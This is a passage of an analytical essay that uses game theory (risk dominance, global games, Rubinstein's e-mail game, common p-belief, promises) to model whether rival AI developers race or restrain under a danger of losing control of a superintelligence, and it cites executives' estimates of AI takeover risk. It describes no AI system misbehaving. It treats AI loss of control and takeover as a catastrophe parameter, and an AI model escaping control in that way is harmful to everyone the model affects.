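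### Attitudes to risk

Risk aversion can make racing risk dominant where restraint would otherwise be. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which the money payoffs, in the notation used here, are R = 16, S = 0, T = 7 and P = 8. If the other player is equally likely to restrain or race, restraint brings an average of 8 and racing 7.5, so restraint is risk dominant for players who care only about the average. If the players are risk averse and value each sum at its square root, restraint is worth an average of 2 and racing about 2.74, so racing is risk dominant.

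One action is called safer than another if greater risk aversion can only widen the range of beliefs at which a player prefers it. With two actions and two possible states, this happens when its payoffs lie within the range of the other action's payoffs. Racing meets this condition whenever the worked model is an assurance game. At 15% danger with l = 10, restraint brings either 0 or −22, while racing brings either −5 or −13.5. A more risk-averse developer therefore needs more confidence that its rival will restrain before it does so itself.

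This applies if the four payoffs are certain outcomes, but they are averages, since each race may or may not end in catastrophe. A developer that is risk averse about the technology itself gives C more weight relative to W, which lowers the crossover. The overall effect of caution depends on whether a developer worries more about being let down by its rival or about losing control of its own system.

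### Learning by trial and error

Some researchers study equilibrium selection in large populations of imperfectly rational players, who play the same game repeatedly, adapt to others' past behavior and occasionally make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" keep disturbing it. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose their best reply to an incomplete record of past play. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium. In symmetric coordination games with two players and two actions, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

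The long-run outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to tip the population. Imagine 100 developers, randomly paired, at 15% danger with l = 10. If all of them race, 63 have to restrain by mistake before restraint becomes the best response, but if all of them restrain, only 38 have to race by mistake before racing does. As mistakes become rarer, both shifts become less likely, but the shift to restraint becomes less likely much faster because it needs more mistakes. In the long run the population is nearly always racing, even though every member would be better off if they all restrained.

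Mailath and colleagues also found that if both actions have the same worst possible payoff, the population always settles on the equilibrium that pays more. In an assurance game, this requires S to equal T. The worked model never meets that condition, because T is greater than S by (1 − d)(W + l).

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, added attitudes to risk. In their model, players value a gamble x at (1/β) log E[e^(βx)], where E is the average. A positive β gives more weight to good results, a negative β gives more weight to bad ones, and at β = 0 players go by the simple average. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and another has the better worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking populations settle on the first and sufficiently risk-averse populations on the second.

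In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' examples, R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 3. The critical belief is 60%, so a population that goes by average payoffs ends up racing. In the version with random mistakes, their formula gives a switch to restraint at β of about 0.28, where a player values an even chance of 4 or 0 at roughly 2.5 instead of its average of 2. Restraint therefore requires a taste for risk in this example, though a fairly mild one is enough. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that restraint would win whatever the players' attitudes to risk if it had both the higher equilibrium payoff and the better worst case.

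These results apply only after a long time. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Ellison's finding that random mistakes can take a very long time to move a population between equilibria. Suppose the 100 developers above all start by restraining, and each has a 1% chance of racing by mistake in any round. The chance of 38 or more mistakes in the same round is less than one in 10^48. Over any period people care about, the starting point would therefore matter far more than the long-run prediction. Switching can be quicker if players mainly respond to a few neighbours, since a small cluster can switch first and the change can then spread.

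The prediction also depends on how often players make mistakes in each state. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any stable state can be the one that survives. For example, if developers experiment more when a race is going badly than when restraint is going well, mutual restraint could last longer even though it takes fewer mistakes to end restraint than to end the race. Risk dominance can also fail to predict what a population learns when more than two players meet at a time. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, found that the risk-dominant strategy can then attract the population from a smaller range of starting points than its rival.

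These populations are a poor model of a handful of AI developers. If two developers take turns responding to each other's latest choice, one mistake is enough to move them from racing to restraint or from restraint to racing, so counting mistakes no longer favours either equilibrium. Real developers also know whom they are dealing with and can look ahead, whereas Young's players only react to the past. A developer might therefore restrain itself to change what its rival expects.

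The players may not get many rounds to learn from. If each race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten separate races without one is just under 20%. In the worked model, even a second race is impossible because the first superintelligence settles the outcome for everyone.

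## Small private doubts about the danger: the global games result

Harsanyi and Selten offered risk dominance as a default for players who know nothing useful about each other. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) derives the same threshold for players who know almost everything about each other. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them privately, with slight noise. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that, for two players with two actions each, step-by-step reasoning about the other player rules out everything except the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks towards zero.

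The obvious source of uncertainty in an AI race is d, the danger. Two developers with their own safety teams might estimate it at 14.8% and 15.3%. If both knew for certain that the danger was 15%, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. It stops being one when each has only its own estimate and knows the other does too, even if the two estimates are almost certain to be very close.

### The worked model with noisy estimates

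Setting W = 1, l = 1 and C = 9 leaves the thresholds unchanged. R is 0, T is 1 − 10d, P is −9d and S is −1 − 8d. The critical belief is then

**q\* = (1 − d) / (9d)**

As before, this is 100% at the crossover of 10% and falls to 50% at about 18.2%, where restraint becomes risk dominant.

Now suppose each developer's estimate is the true d plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Neither developer had prior information about d, each works out its payoffs from its own estimate, and both know how the errors arise. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use much the same assumptions to explain van Damme and Carlsson's original example, in which two players decide whether to invest. A developer with an estimate of 15% thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be above 15% as below it. The gap between the two estimates has a standard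 deviation of 1.4 points, because it combines two errors.

### How racing spreads upward

Below 10%, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this range a dominance region.

A developer that estimates the danger at 11% would restrain if it were sure its rival would too. But there is a 24% chance that the rival's estimate is below 10%, in which case the rival will race. So even if the rival restrains at every estimate above 10%, the developer can be only 76% confident of the rival's restraint, and at 11% danger it needs to be 90% confident. Its average payoff would be −0.45 from restraint and −0.31 from racing, so it races.

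The same goes for every estimate up to 11.5%. Both developers can work this out, so each knows that the other will race if its estimate is below 11.5%. A developer whose estimate is 12% now has to worry that its rival's is below 11.5%, so the developer at 12% races too. This second round rules out restraint up to 12.6%, the third up to 13.4% and the fourth up to 14.0%. The steps get shorter, and the boundary approaches 18.2% without passing it.

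If the errors are a tenth as large, the first round reaches only 10.3%. The process then takes many more rounds but still ends at 18.2%. So for dangers between 10% and 18%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the danger is known for certain, but it disappears under any noise of this kind, however slight. With one-point errors and a true danger of 15%, the chance that a given developer restrains is less than one in a thousand.

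A developer with an estimate of 15% has to care about what happens below 10%, even though it is nearly certain that the danger isn't that low, because of what the developers know about each other's knowledge. Suppose errors can never exceed one point. The developer knows that the danger is at least 14%. It also knows that its rival's estimate is at least 13%, so the rival knows the danger is at least 12%. And it knows that its rival knows that it knows the danger is at least 10%. One more step takes this lower bound below the crossover. Smaller errors mean more steps, but the bound always falls below the crossover eventually.

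Morris and Shin call this a "grain of doubt" with large consequences and note that van Damme later connected it to Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attacks.

### Even odds at the switching point

The process stops at 18.2%, the risk-dominance threshold, because q\* is one half there. Suppose both developers race below some estimate k and restrain above it. A developer whose estimate is exactly k must find the two actions equally good, because if it strictly preferred restraint, it would also restrain slightly below k. It thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below k, so it gives the rival a 50% chance of restraining. At that probability, restraint and racing are equally good only if q\* is one half.

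Harsanyi and Selten derived even odds from an assumption about players' ignorance. In the global game, even odds follow from the information each side has, and they apply only at the switching point. Suppose the rival restrains when its estimate of the danger is above 18.2%, and estimates have one-point errors. A developer whose own estimate is 20% is then about 90% sure that the rival will restrain.

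The developers can have different payoffs. *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) gives a short proof that, if each developer has its own switching point, the probabilities of restraint that the two expect from each other at their own points add up to 1. Take the earlier pair in which one developer fears losing as much as it values winning (l = 1) and the other fears losing as much as a catastrophe (l = 9). With very small errors, both switch at about 26%, as the product rule also gives. At that danger, the first developer needs to be 31% confident and the second 69%. The more fearful developer's switching point is slightly above the other's, and this small gap is enough to produce those two beliefs.

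Morris and Shin argue that developers don't have to go through twenty rounds of this reasoning. A developer can estimate the danger, suppose that its rival is equally likely to restrain or race, and choose the better action. This rule gives the same choice as the full reasoning at every estimate, even though the even-odds belief is wrong away from the switching point. That answers the objection that the reasoning is too elaborate for anyone to carry out, but it doesn't show that real developers, who have some evidence about each other, follow the rule.

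These small doubts leave both sides worse off. In the investment example, the players do better if both invest than if neither does whenever the return is above 0, but with tiny errors they invest only when it is above one half. In the worked model, the doubt alone prevents mutual restraint when the danger is between 10% and 18%.

### Above the threshold

In the second half of Van Damme and Carlsson's result, restraint spreads downward. A developer with an extremely high estimate of the danger restrains whatever its rival does. One with a slightly lower estimate restrains because its rival probably will, and so on down to the same threshold. This argument requires a second dominance region, at the top, where restraint is better even against a rival that races.

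The worked model has no range of danger in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, because racing is the better reply to racing at every danger short of certainty. Even at d = 1, a developer facing a racing rival gets −9 whether it restrains or races. If a developer expects its rival to race at every estimate, its best reply is to do the same. Universal racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and the argument doesn't rule it out.

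Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, found that a game with no dominance regions has exactly three equilibria when the noise is small enough: always cooperate, always defect, and switch from one to the other near the risk-dominance threshold. On this account, dominance regions only ensure that each player switches somewhere. The worked model has the bottom region, which rules out the equilibrium in which players show restraint at every estimate. This leaves two equilibria: players always race, or they switch at 18.2%.

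Small doubts rule out restraint when the danger is below 18%, while above that level restraint is possible but not guaranteed. A developer that puts the danger at 40%, and is sure that its rival's estimate is similar, can still race only because it expects its rival to race.

The same pattern appears in political scientists' models of revolt. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt) studies two players, such as officers considering a coup, who are unsure what success would be worth. If we replace the coup with restraint, R is the unknown payoff and P − S is the fixed loss from acting alone. Never acting is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium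 in which players act on any sufficiently favourable signal exists only if the loss from acting alone is below a certain limit.

Their players can be very uncertain, which also allows a stranger equilibrium. Players act when their signals are moderately good but hold back when the signals are best, because each expects the other to hold back then too. In the AI case, developers would restrain at moderate estimates of the danger and race at the highest ones. This can't happen in the worked model when errors are very small, because both ends of the range where developers restrain would have to be at the 18.2% threshold.

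### When a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe

The missing region appears if the second system also matters. Suppose that when both developers race, the loser finishes a system too, and loses control of it with the same probability d, independently of whether the winner keeps control. If the winner keeps control and the loser does not, there is still a catastrophe with probability m.

P then falls from −9d to −9d − 9md(1 − d). S doesn't change, because a lone restrainer has no system to lose control of. The loss from restraining alone becomes

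**P − S = (1 − d)(1 − 9md)**

which is negative when d is greater than 1/(9m). Above that level, joining a race adds more danger than it saves in losses, so restraint is best whatever the rival does.

| Chance m that a loser's uncontrolled system causes catastrophe | Restraint best whatever the rival does | Switching point with tiny errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 18.2%, but universal racing also survives |
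| 25% | Above 44% | 15.5% |
| 50% | Above 22% | 13.4% |
| 100% | Above 11.1% | 10.5% |

If m is below one in nine, there is still no such region. If m is 25%, the region starts at 44% danger. That is far from the middle of the range of estimates, but the theorem only requires that estimates that high be possible. A developer that estimates the danger at 43% then restrains because its rival's estimate may well be above 44%. Restraint spreads down to 15.5% in the same way as racing spread up, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

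This argument depends heavily on beliefs about extreme cases. If both developers consider a danger above 44% absurd, and each knows this about the other, restraint has no starting point from which to spread. Likewise, racing has no starting point if everyone is sure that the danger is at least 12% and sure that everyone else is sure of this too. In practice, the upper extreme seems more doubtful, because it is much easier to find people in AI who put the danger below 10% than people who would stop building even if a rival were certain to carry on.

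### More players and more actions

In 1998 Morris and Shin used the method to explain attacks on currencies, and this led to a large applied literature, including work on bank runs. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, sets out the model. A government holds its exchange rate above the market level, and each of many speculators can pay a cost t to bet against it. The government gives up if the share of speculators attacking reaches a, which is lower when the economy is weaker. With nearly exact private signals there is one cutoff, at which

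**(1 − a) × (profit if the peg breaks) = t**

A speculator at the cutoff thinks every share of attackers from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so it believes the peg will break with probability 1 − *a*. This uniform belief replaces even odds when there are many players. Morris and Shin explain that a player who starts with no idea of the state learns nothing from its own signal about where it ranks among the others.

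With one equilibrium instead of several, it is possible to predict what a policy would do. In Yildiz's version, a higher t makes attacks rarer. In the worked model (with m back at zero), if a developer that races incurs a penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the prize, whatever its rival does, the crossover falls from 10% to 8% and the switching point from 18.2% to 14.5%. The penalty also creates a top dominance region, because restraint is now better against a racer when the danger is above 80%. On paper, then, a modest penalty eliminates universal racing, which it couldn't do at 15% or 20% danger if both sides knew d exactly. But I expect few developers would change their plans because of what they would do at 80% danger.

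*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends the theorem to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. As the noise vanishes, only one pattern of play survives, but which one may depend on details of the noise, such as whether large errors are more common in one direction. A table reproduced by Oyama shows that this dependence cannot arise with two developers choosing between restraint and racing, or with any number of identical developers. It can arise with three developers who have different payoffs, even if each has only two actions. In a race between several unequal companies, it may therefore be impossible to predict which outcome the theory selects without knowing the exact form of their errors.

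### When the quality of the information is unknown

So far the developers have known how accurate their estimates are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, asks what happens if they don't know this and judge each action by its worst case across the levels of accuracy they consider possible.

In one of Ui's examples, many players can invest in a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. It succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of them invest. Each player gets a signal about whether conditions are good or bad. The signal is right with some probability between 50% and 100%, but nobody knows the probability. A player with a bad signal fears that the signal is perfect, and stays out. A player with a good signal fears that signals are worthless, in which case half of the others have bad signals and will stay out, and so also stays out. Nobody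 invests, even though investment by all would still be an equilibrium if everyone knew that the signals were worthless.

Ui finds that, in general, information of uncertain quality pushes players towards an action with a constant payoff, which here is staying out. Information known to be poor pushes them towards the action that would be best, before they see any signal, if every level of participation by others were equally likely. These two effects can favour different actions.

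The finding doesn't apply directly to the worked model, because neither action there has a constant payoff, but a developer can still use the worst-case rule. Suppose it thinks the danger is between 15% and 25% and the chance of its rival restraining is between 30% and 70%. At the midpoints, restraint brings −1.3 and racing −1.4, so it restrains. The worst case for both actions is a danger of 25% and a 30% chance of restraint, where restraint brings −2.10 and racing −2.03, so a developer following the worst-case rule races.

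The two doubts have opposite effects. If only the danger is in doubt and the rival's restraint stays at 50%, the worst case favours restraint by more than before (−1.50 for restraint against −1.88 for racing). If only the rival is in doubt and the danger stays at 20%, the worst case favours racing (−1.82 for restraint against −1.56 for racing). Ui argues that doubt about the danger tends to produce doubt about the rival, since a developer that can't tell how good its own information is can't tell what information its rival has.

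### Disagreement about AI risk is not small noise

In the theorem, both sides measure the same quantity, make small independent errors and agree on how the errors arise. Views about AI risk don't look much like this. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". They have access to much the same published research, so the gap probably comes more from how they interpret it than from measurement errors.

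The size of the gap matters less than what developers believe about each other's views. Morris and Shin show that if players start with no idea of the state and care only about their own estimates, the switching point is the same however large the errors are. Large errors alone would therefore leave it at 18.2%.

The developers may share a starting view of d. Suppose that view has a standard deviation of five points and their private estimates have five-point errors too. If the shared view is centred on 15%, both race whatever their private estimates, because a developer with a high estimate puts much of it down to error and expects its rival's to be lower. If it is centred on 20%, there is an equilibrium in which a developer restrains whenever its updated view of the danger exceeds a threshold just above 10%. Yildiz shows for the investment example that if the shared view is precise enough,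 the switching point can be anywhere, depending on that view, even when the private errors are tiny.

Yildiz also describes a 2019 model, developed with Morris, in which conditions change over time, sometimes by large jumps. After a large enough jump, only one action is reasonable. Otherwise, both can remain reasonable, and players may carry on as before. If AI developers behaved like this, a gradual rise in the estimated danger from 15% to 25% could leave a race in place, while a sudden rise might end it. This would again require a level of danger at which restraint is best whatever the rival does.

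The developers may also know that they disagree. A developer that puts the danger at 20%, and knows that its rival puts it at 5%, expects the rival to race and races too. This doesn't require a chain of doubts, and more precise estimates wouldn't help. But if one developer puts the danger at 12% and the other at 40%, and each knows the other's estimate, both are above the crossover and mutual restraint is an equilibrium again. To hold back, the first developer needs to be 81% confident that the second will too, and the second needs to be 17% confident of the first. Restraint is therefore risk dominant, though barely, because the two figures add up to just under 100%.

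That depends on each side believing what the other says about the danger. Morris and Shin consider letting the players in the investment example tell each other their signals. Honest exchange can lead to the efficient outcome, but not if each player gains from the other's investment even when it doesn't plan to invest itself. Aumann made the same point about the stag hunt. It also applies to the developers, so each has a reason to exaggerate the danger to the other.

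Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, go further and drop the assumption that players share a starting view. They regard the shared view and the noisy signals in global games as mostly a roundabout way of making players unsure what others will do. They find that a game with many players still has a single outcome if it is sufficiently well understood among the players that each thinks itself equally likely to hold any rank in the population. For two developers, this means that each thinks the other is equally likely to be more or less worried than itself.

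AI developers may well not think that. Suppose each sees itself as the careful one and, whatever its own estimate, thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival is more worried. People who disagree about the evidence can both believe this, although van Damme and Carlsson's assumptions rule it out because the two probabilities at the switching points must add up to 1. Each developer then switches where q\* is 20%, so racing spreads up to a danger of 36% instead of 18%. If each instead put that chance at 80%, racing would stop spreading at about 12%.

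## Doubts about what others know, and what public statements can do

Two developers can have the same accurate estimate of the danger and still race, because neither is sure what the other knows. In the global game, this doubt came from measurement errors, but it can also come from uncertainty about whether a message arrived.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two labs can both know about a danger without it being common knowledge. Suppose an outside tester sends both labs the same confidential report, which estimates the danger at 15%, and both read it. If neither can tell whether the other has read it, each has to allow for a rival that still thinks the danger is 5% and races.

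### The electronic mail game

The labs may be unable to fix this by confirming that they have read the report. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a case in which no number of confirmations is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through it with two people whose e-mail systems exchange messages automatically. Two labs can take the place of the two people, with the payoffs of the worked model (W = 10, l = 10, C = 90).

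The danger is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability, and only Lab A can find out which. At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so A races. At 15% it is an assurance game in which each lab needs to be 63% confident that the other will hold back before it does the same. If A finds that the danger is 15%, its system sends B a warning. B's system confirms receipt, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each lab sees only how many messages its own system has sent and received.

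- If B has received nothing, either the danger is 5% or the warning went missing. B is 99% sure that it's the former, so it races.
- If A has sent the warning and heard nothing back, either the warning got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B races. A can therefore be at most 49.75% confident that B will restrain. Restraint would bring −11.1 at best, and racing −9.3, so A races even though it knows that the danger is 15%.
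- If B has received the warning, confirmed it and heard nothing more, it faces the same odds about its confirmation. A is slightly more likely than not to be in the position just described, so B races too.

The same reasoning applies at every later stage. However many messages a lab has received, the last one it sent has gone unanswered and probably never arrived. When the danger is 15%, there is an 82% chance that at least 20 messages get through. Both labs then know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on for about twenty levels, but they still race. If the danger were common knowledge, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

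Racing spreads like this only at some levels of danger. If the higher figure were 20% instead of 15%, each lab would need to be only 44% confident. A's 49.75% would be enough, so there would be an equilibrium in which A restrains after sending the warning and B restrains after receiving it. With a channel this reliable, the confirmations fail only where racing is risk dominant.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Balbus and colleagues find a similar result for a very large population, where a signal travels around a circle of players until it dies out.

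But the result depends on the exchange being open-ended. Suppose the labs agree in advance that A will send one warning and B will not reply. After sending it, A is 99% sure that it arrived, since silence no longer suggests that anything went wrong. If B receives the warning, it is certain of the danger and knows that A is too. Both can now restrain at 15%. If they agree on a sequence of 20 messages instead, they can both restrain only if all 20 arrive. The chance of that is 82%, because each added confirmation could be lost and leave one of them waiting.

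### Common p-belief

A is never certain that the single warning arrived, so the warning creates common p-belief rather than common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines this weaker condition. A fact is common p-belief if each player gives it a probability of at least p, gives a probability of at least p to the others doing so too, and so on without end. Common knowledge is essentially the case where p is 100%.

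Monderer and Samet showed how to identify common p-belief without checking infinitely many levels of belief. They call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. They proved that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred that also leads everyone to believe the fact with probability at least p. The arrival of the single warning is such an event for p = 99%, because B sees it arrive and A is 99% sure that it did. In the open-ended exchange, the danger never becomes common p-belief for any p above 49.75%.

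As Morris and Shin explain, a p-dominant equilibrium can be played whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. For mutual restraint, the required p is the critical belief q\*. At 15% danger, q\* is 63%, so mutual restraint can be played if the danger is common 63%-belief. A lab that assigns at least 63% probability to the danger being common 63%-belief expects its rival to restrain with at least that probability, so restraint is its best response.

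So the labs don't need perfect communication, but having many levels can't make up for too low a p at any one of them. At 15% danger, 99% belief at every level is more than enough, but twenty levels of outright knowledge followed by a 49.75% belief are not enough.

### Which equilibria survive small doubts

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game that almost certainly has the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. This test is demanding because it covers every such game, whatever the players know. For example, there might be a 1% chance that one developer is under secret orders to race, and the players might have any information at all about whether it is.

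In an earlier version of the paper, Kajii and Morris (1995) found that in a two-player, two-action game with two equilibria like those here, only the risk-dominant one is robust, leaving ties aside. In the worked model with l = 10, the robust equilibrium is mutual racing when the danger is below 18.2% and mutual restraint when it is above. The global game selected the same equilibrium when doubts came from noisy measurement, but this result covers doubts of any form, provided that they are unlikely enough at the outset.

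The reason lies in a link between how likely a fact is and how likely it is to be common p-belief. For two players with the same p, below one half, Kajii and Morris show that if the payoffs differ from the usual ones with probability ε, they fail to be common p-belief with probability at most

**ε(1 − p) / (1 − 2p)**

At 20% danger, p is 44%, so the multiplier is 5. A 1% chance of secret orders then leaves an equilibrium in which both developers restrain at least 95% of the time. At 19% danger, the multiplier is 10. At 15% danger, p is above one half, so there is no such guarantee. However small the chance of secret orders, some pattern of information would make both developers race every time.

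This protection requires the developers to initially assign the same probability to each possibility. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two people with different starting probabilities are both nearly certain of a fact, but it is not common p-belief even for small values of p. Developers who disagree about AI risk may therefore have less protection at 20% danger than the formula implies.

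Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, challenge the search for a robust equilibrium. They show that if an action could be rational for a player in the original game, it is the only rational action under some set of beliefs that match, or almost match, the original ones up to as many levels as one likes.

Their main example is a pair of electronic mail games, and a similar game can be built in the worked model. As in the previous section, suppose that a losing lab's uncontrolled system causes a catastrophe with probability 25%. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does if danger is above 44%. At 15% danger, each lab needs to be 53% confident that its rival will show restraint. Suppose also that the channel between the labs loses half of all messages. A lab waiting for a reply then thinks there is a two-thirds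 chance that its last message never arrived.

If the alternative to a 15% danger is a 5% danger, a lab that hears nothing races, and as before, so do labs at every later stage. If the alternative is 50%, a lab that hears nothing restrains. The lab at the next stage is two-thirds sure that its rival has heard nothing, which is more than the 53% it needs to restrain, so it restrains too, and so do labs at every later stage. In both versions, two labs that have exchanged ten messages know that the danger is 15% and have the same first levels of knowledge about what the other knows, but they race in the first version and restrain in the second.

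Weinstein and Yildiz explain why this doesn't contradict Kajii and Morris, who require the doubts to be improbable at the outset. The e-mail versions instead begin with even odds that the danger isn't 15%. Weinstein and Yildiz look only at what players believe when they choose, which seems closer to AI developers' situation, because the developers never started from agreed odds and then received signals with known error rates.

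However, their theorem assumes that for each action there is some possible situation in which it is best whatever the others do. Penta (2013) calls this assumption unnecessarily demanding in many settings. In the basic worked model, only the winner's system matters, so no danger short of certainty makes restraint the best response to a racing rival. Doubts about the danger can therefore make racing the only rational choice, but they cannot do the same for restraint.

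### Does anyone reason this far?

A lab that has received ten confirmations is unlikely to reason back through ten steps to a rival that received none. If both labs reason through only three steps, each may regard the matter as settled after a few messages and exercise restraint. Both would then be better off than if they had followed the argument to its end.

In the global game, the even-odds rule that Morris and Shin recommend leads to the same choices without any such reasoning. The rule is less convincing for the electronic mail game. A lab with ten confirmations can see that it and its rival have been exchanging messages successfully, so it has no obvious reason to think its rival is equally likely to choose either action.

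Weinstein and Yildiz argue that the limits of human reasoning support their view. If people have worked out only a few levels of their beliefs, an observer can't know the higher levels, which may determine the outcome. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, respond that several outcomes can remain possible if there is even slight doubt about how deeply the players reason.

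I think the objection refutes the prediction that labs with a long record of confirmed messages would race. It doesn't remove the problem in the second step of the e-mail game, where a lab only has to think, "If my warning didn't arrive, they will race."

### Public information

People can reach common knowledge without working through the levels of knowledge one at a time. If the heads of two labs sit in the same room while a tester reads out a result, each hears it and sees the other hear it. Unlike a private briefing to each lab, the announcement is p-evident for a p close to 100%.

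Public information also changes the result of the global game. In the version that Morris and Shin study, racing brings 0 and restraint brings θ if the rival restrains too, or θ − 1 if it doesn't. The critical belief is therefore 1 − θ, and both equilibria exist when θ is between 0 and 1. Everyone sees a public estimate y of θ, whose error has a standard deviation of τ. Each player also has a private estimate, whose error has a standard deviation of σ. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate turns out to be, if

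**γ = σ²(σ² + τ²) / (τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)) ≤ 2π**

Otherwise there are several equilibria for some values of y.

The condition comes from the player who is indifferent between restraining and racing. Suppose both players restrain when their updated estimate of θ is above κ. A player whose estimate is exactly κ believes its rival will race with probability Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The player is indifferent only if this probability equals κ. The probability increases with κ, and its maximum slope is √(γ/2π). If the maximum slope is no more than 1, only one value of κ can satisfy the equality. If it is greater than 1, three values can.

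With a public error of 0.1, private errors have to be below about 0.035 for a single equilibrium. Halving the public error to 0.05 lowers that limit to about 0.009, roughly a quarter of its earlier value. Private information therefore has to improve much faster than public information to keep the outcome unique. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) likewise shows that, as both kinds of signal become exact, all the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the private ones. An earlier working paper by Hellwig presents this result as a limit on the global games critique of multiple equilibria.

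Suppose both errors are 0.1 and the public estimate is 0.5. Then γ is about 67, far above 2π (about 6.3). In one equilibrium the developers restrain at almost every θ above 0, and in another they race at almost every θ below 1. The same public estimate makes both equilibria possible, because it lets each developer confidently expect the other to restrain or confidently expect the other to race.

Even when private information is accurate enough to leave only one equilibrium, the content of a public signal affects how willing developers are to restrain. Suppose σ = 2τ² and both errors are tiny. Each developer then bases its estimate of the danger, θ, almost entirely on its private information. Yet if the public estimate is one third, the formula above gives a switching point of about 0.70, compared with 0.50 when the public estimate is neutral. The discouraging public estimate leads each developer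 to expect its rival's estimate to be slightly lower than its own, which is enough to make both cautious about restraining.

Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence that publicity has a value of its own. Michael Chwe found in 1998 that advertisers paid more per viewer for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they were selling things people prefer to buy if others do, such as a type of computer or beer, but not when they were selling products like batteries. In AI, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. By the reasoning above, that knowledge can make joint restraint possible, but a developer at 15% danger still needs a reason to be 63% confident that its rival will take part.

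### Can a promise supply the missing confidence?

A promise of restraint may not give a rival that confidence because, as Aumann argued, it may carry no information. In Aumann's 1990 example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who has decided to race gets 8 if the other restrains and only 7 if the other races, so it will make the same promise as a player who means to restrain. The listener therefore restrains only if it was already at least 87.5% confident that the other player would.

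The argument applies to the worked model too, where a developer that means to race gains this much from being believed:

**T − P = (1 − d)(W + l)/2**

A developer that promises restraint but plans to race gains from persuading its rival to restrain whenever the danger is below 100%. At 15% danger with l = 10, it gets −5 if the rival restrains and −13.5 if the rival doesn't, a difference of 8.5. A greater fear of losing makes the promise more suspect, because with l = 90 the difference rises to 42.5. In Skyrms's stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by lying.

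The economist Joseph Farrell, who studied how costless talk affects games, was more hopeful. He and Matthew Rabin called a promise "self-committing" if the speaker's best choice is to keep it when the listener believes it. A promise to restrain fits this definition. At 15% danger, a developer whose rival believes its promise gets 0 by restraining and −5 by racing, so deceiving the rival would leave it worse off.

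Aumann starts with a speaker who has already decided to race. But in an assurance game, a developer usually races because it doubts the other side's restraint. A speaker who expects its promise to be believed no longer has that doubt, so it should change its mind. One who expects disbelief should race, and loses nothing by promising anyway. Whether a promise has any effect therefore depends on whether both sides expect promises to be believed. There is one equilibrium in which developers make promises and keep them, and another in which they ignore promises and are only as confident in each other as they were before anyone spoke.

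Farrell's reply seems to me the better guide for two developers who are each sure the other is playing an assurance game. It doesn't help against a rival that privately puts the danger at 5%. That rival would get 5 by racing against a developer that trusted it and 0 by keeping its word, so it would make the same promise and break it.

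## Fear that a rival will race whatever happens

Two developers can agree about the danger without knowing each other's motives. Suppose both put the danger at 15%, where the worked model gives −5 for racing alone and 0 for mutual restraint. One of them might still race against a rival it knew to be restraining, because its leaders want the prestige of being first or its investors insist. For that developer T is above R, so it always races. How likely must such a rival be before an ordinary developer, which prefers mutual restraint, races too?

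### Schelling's armed householder

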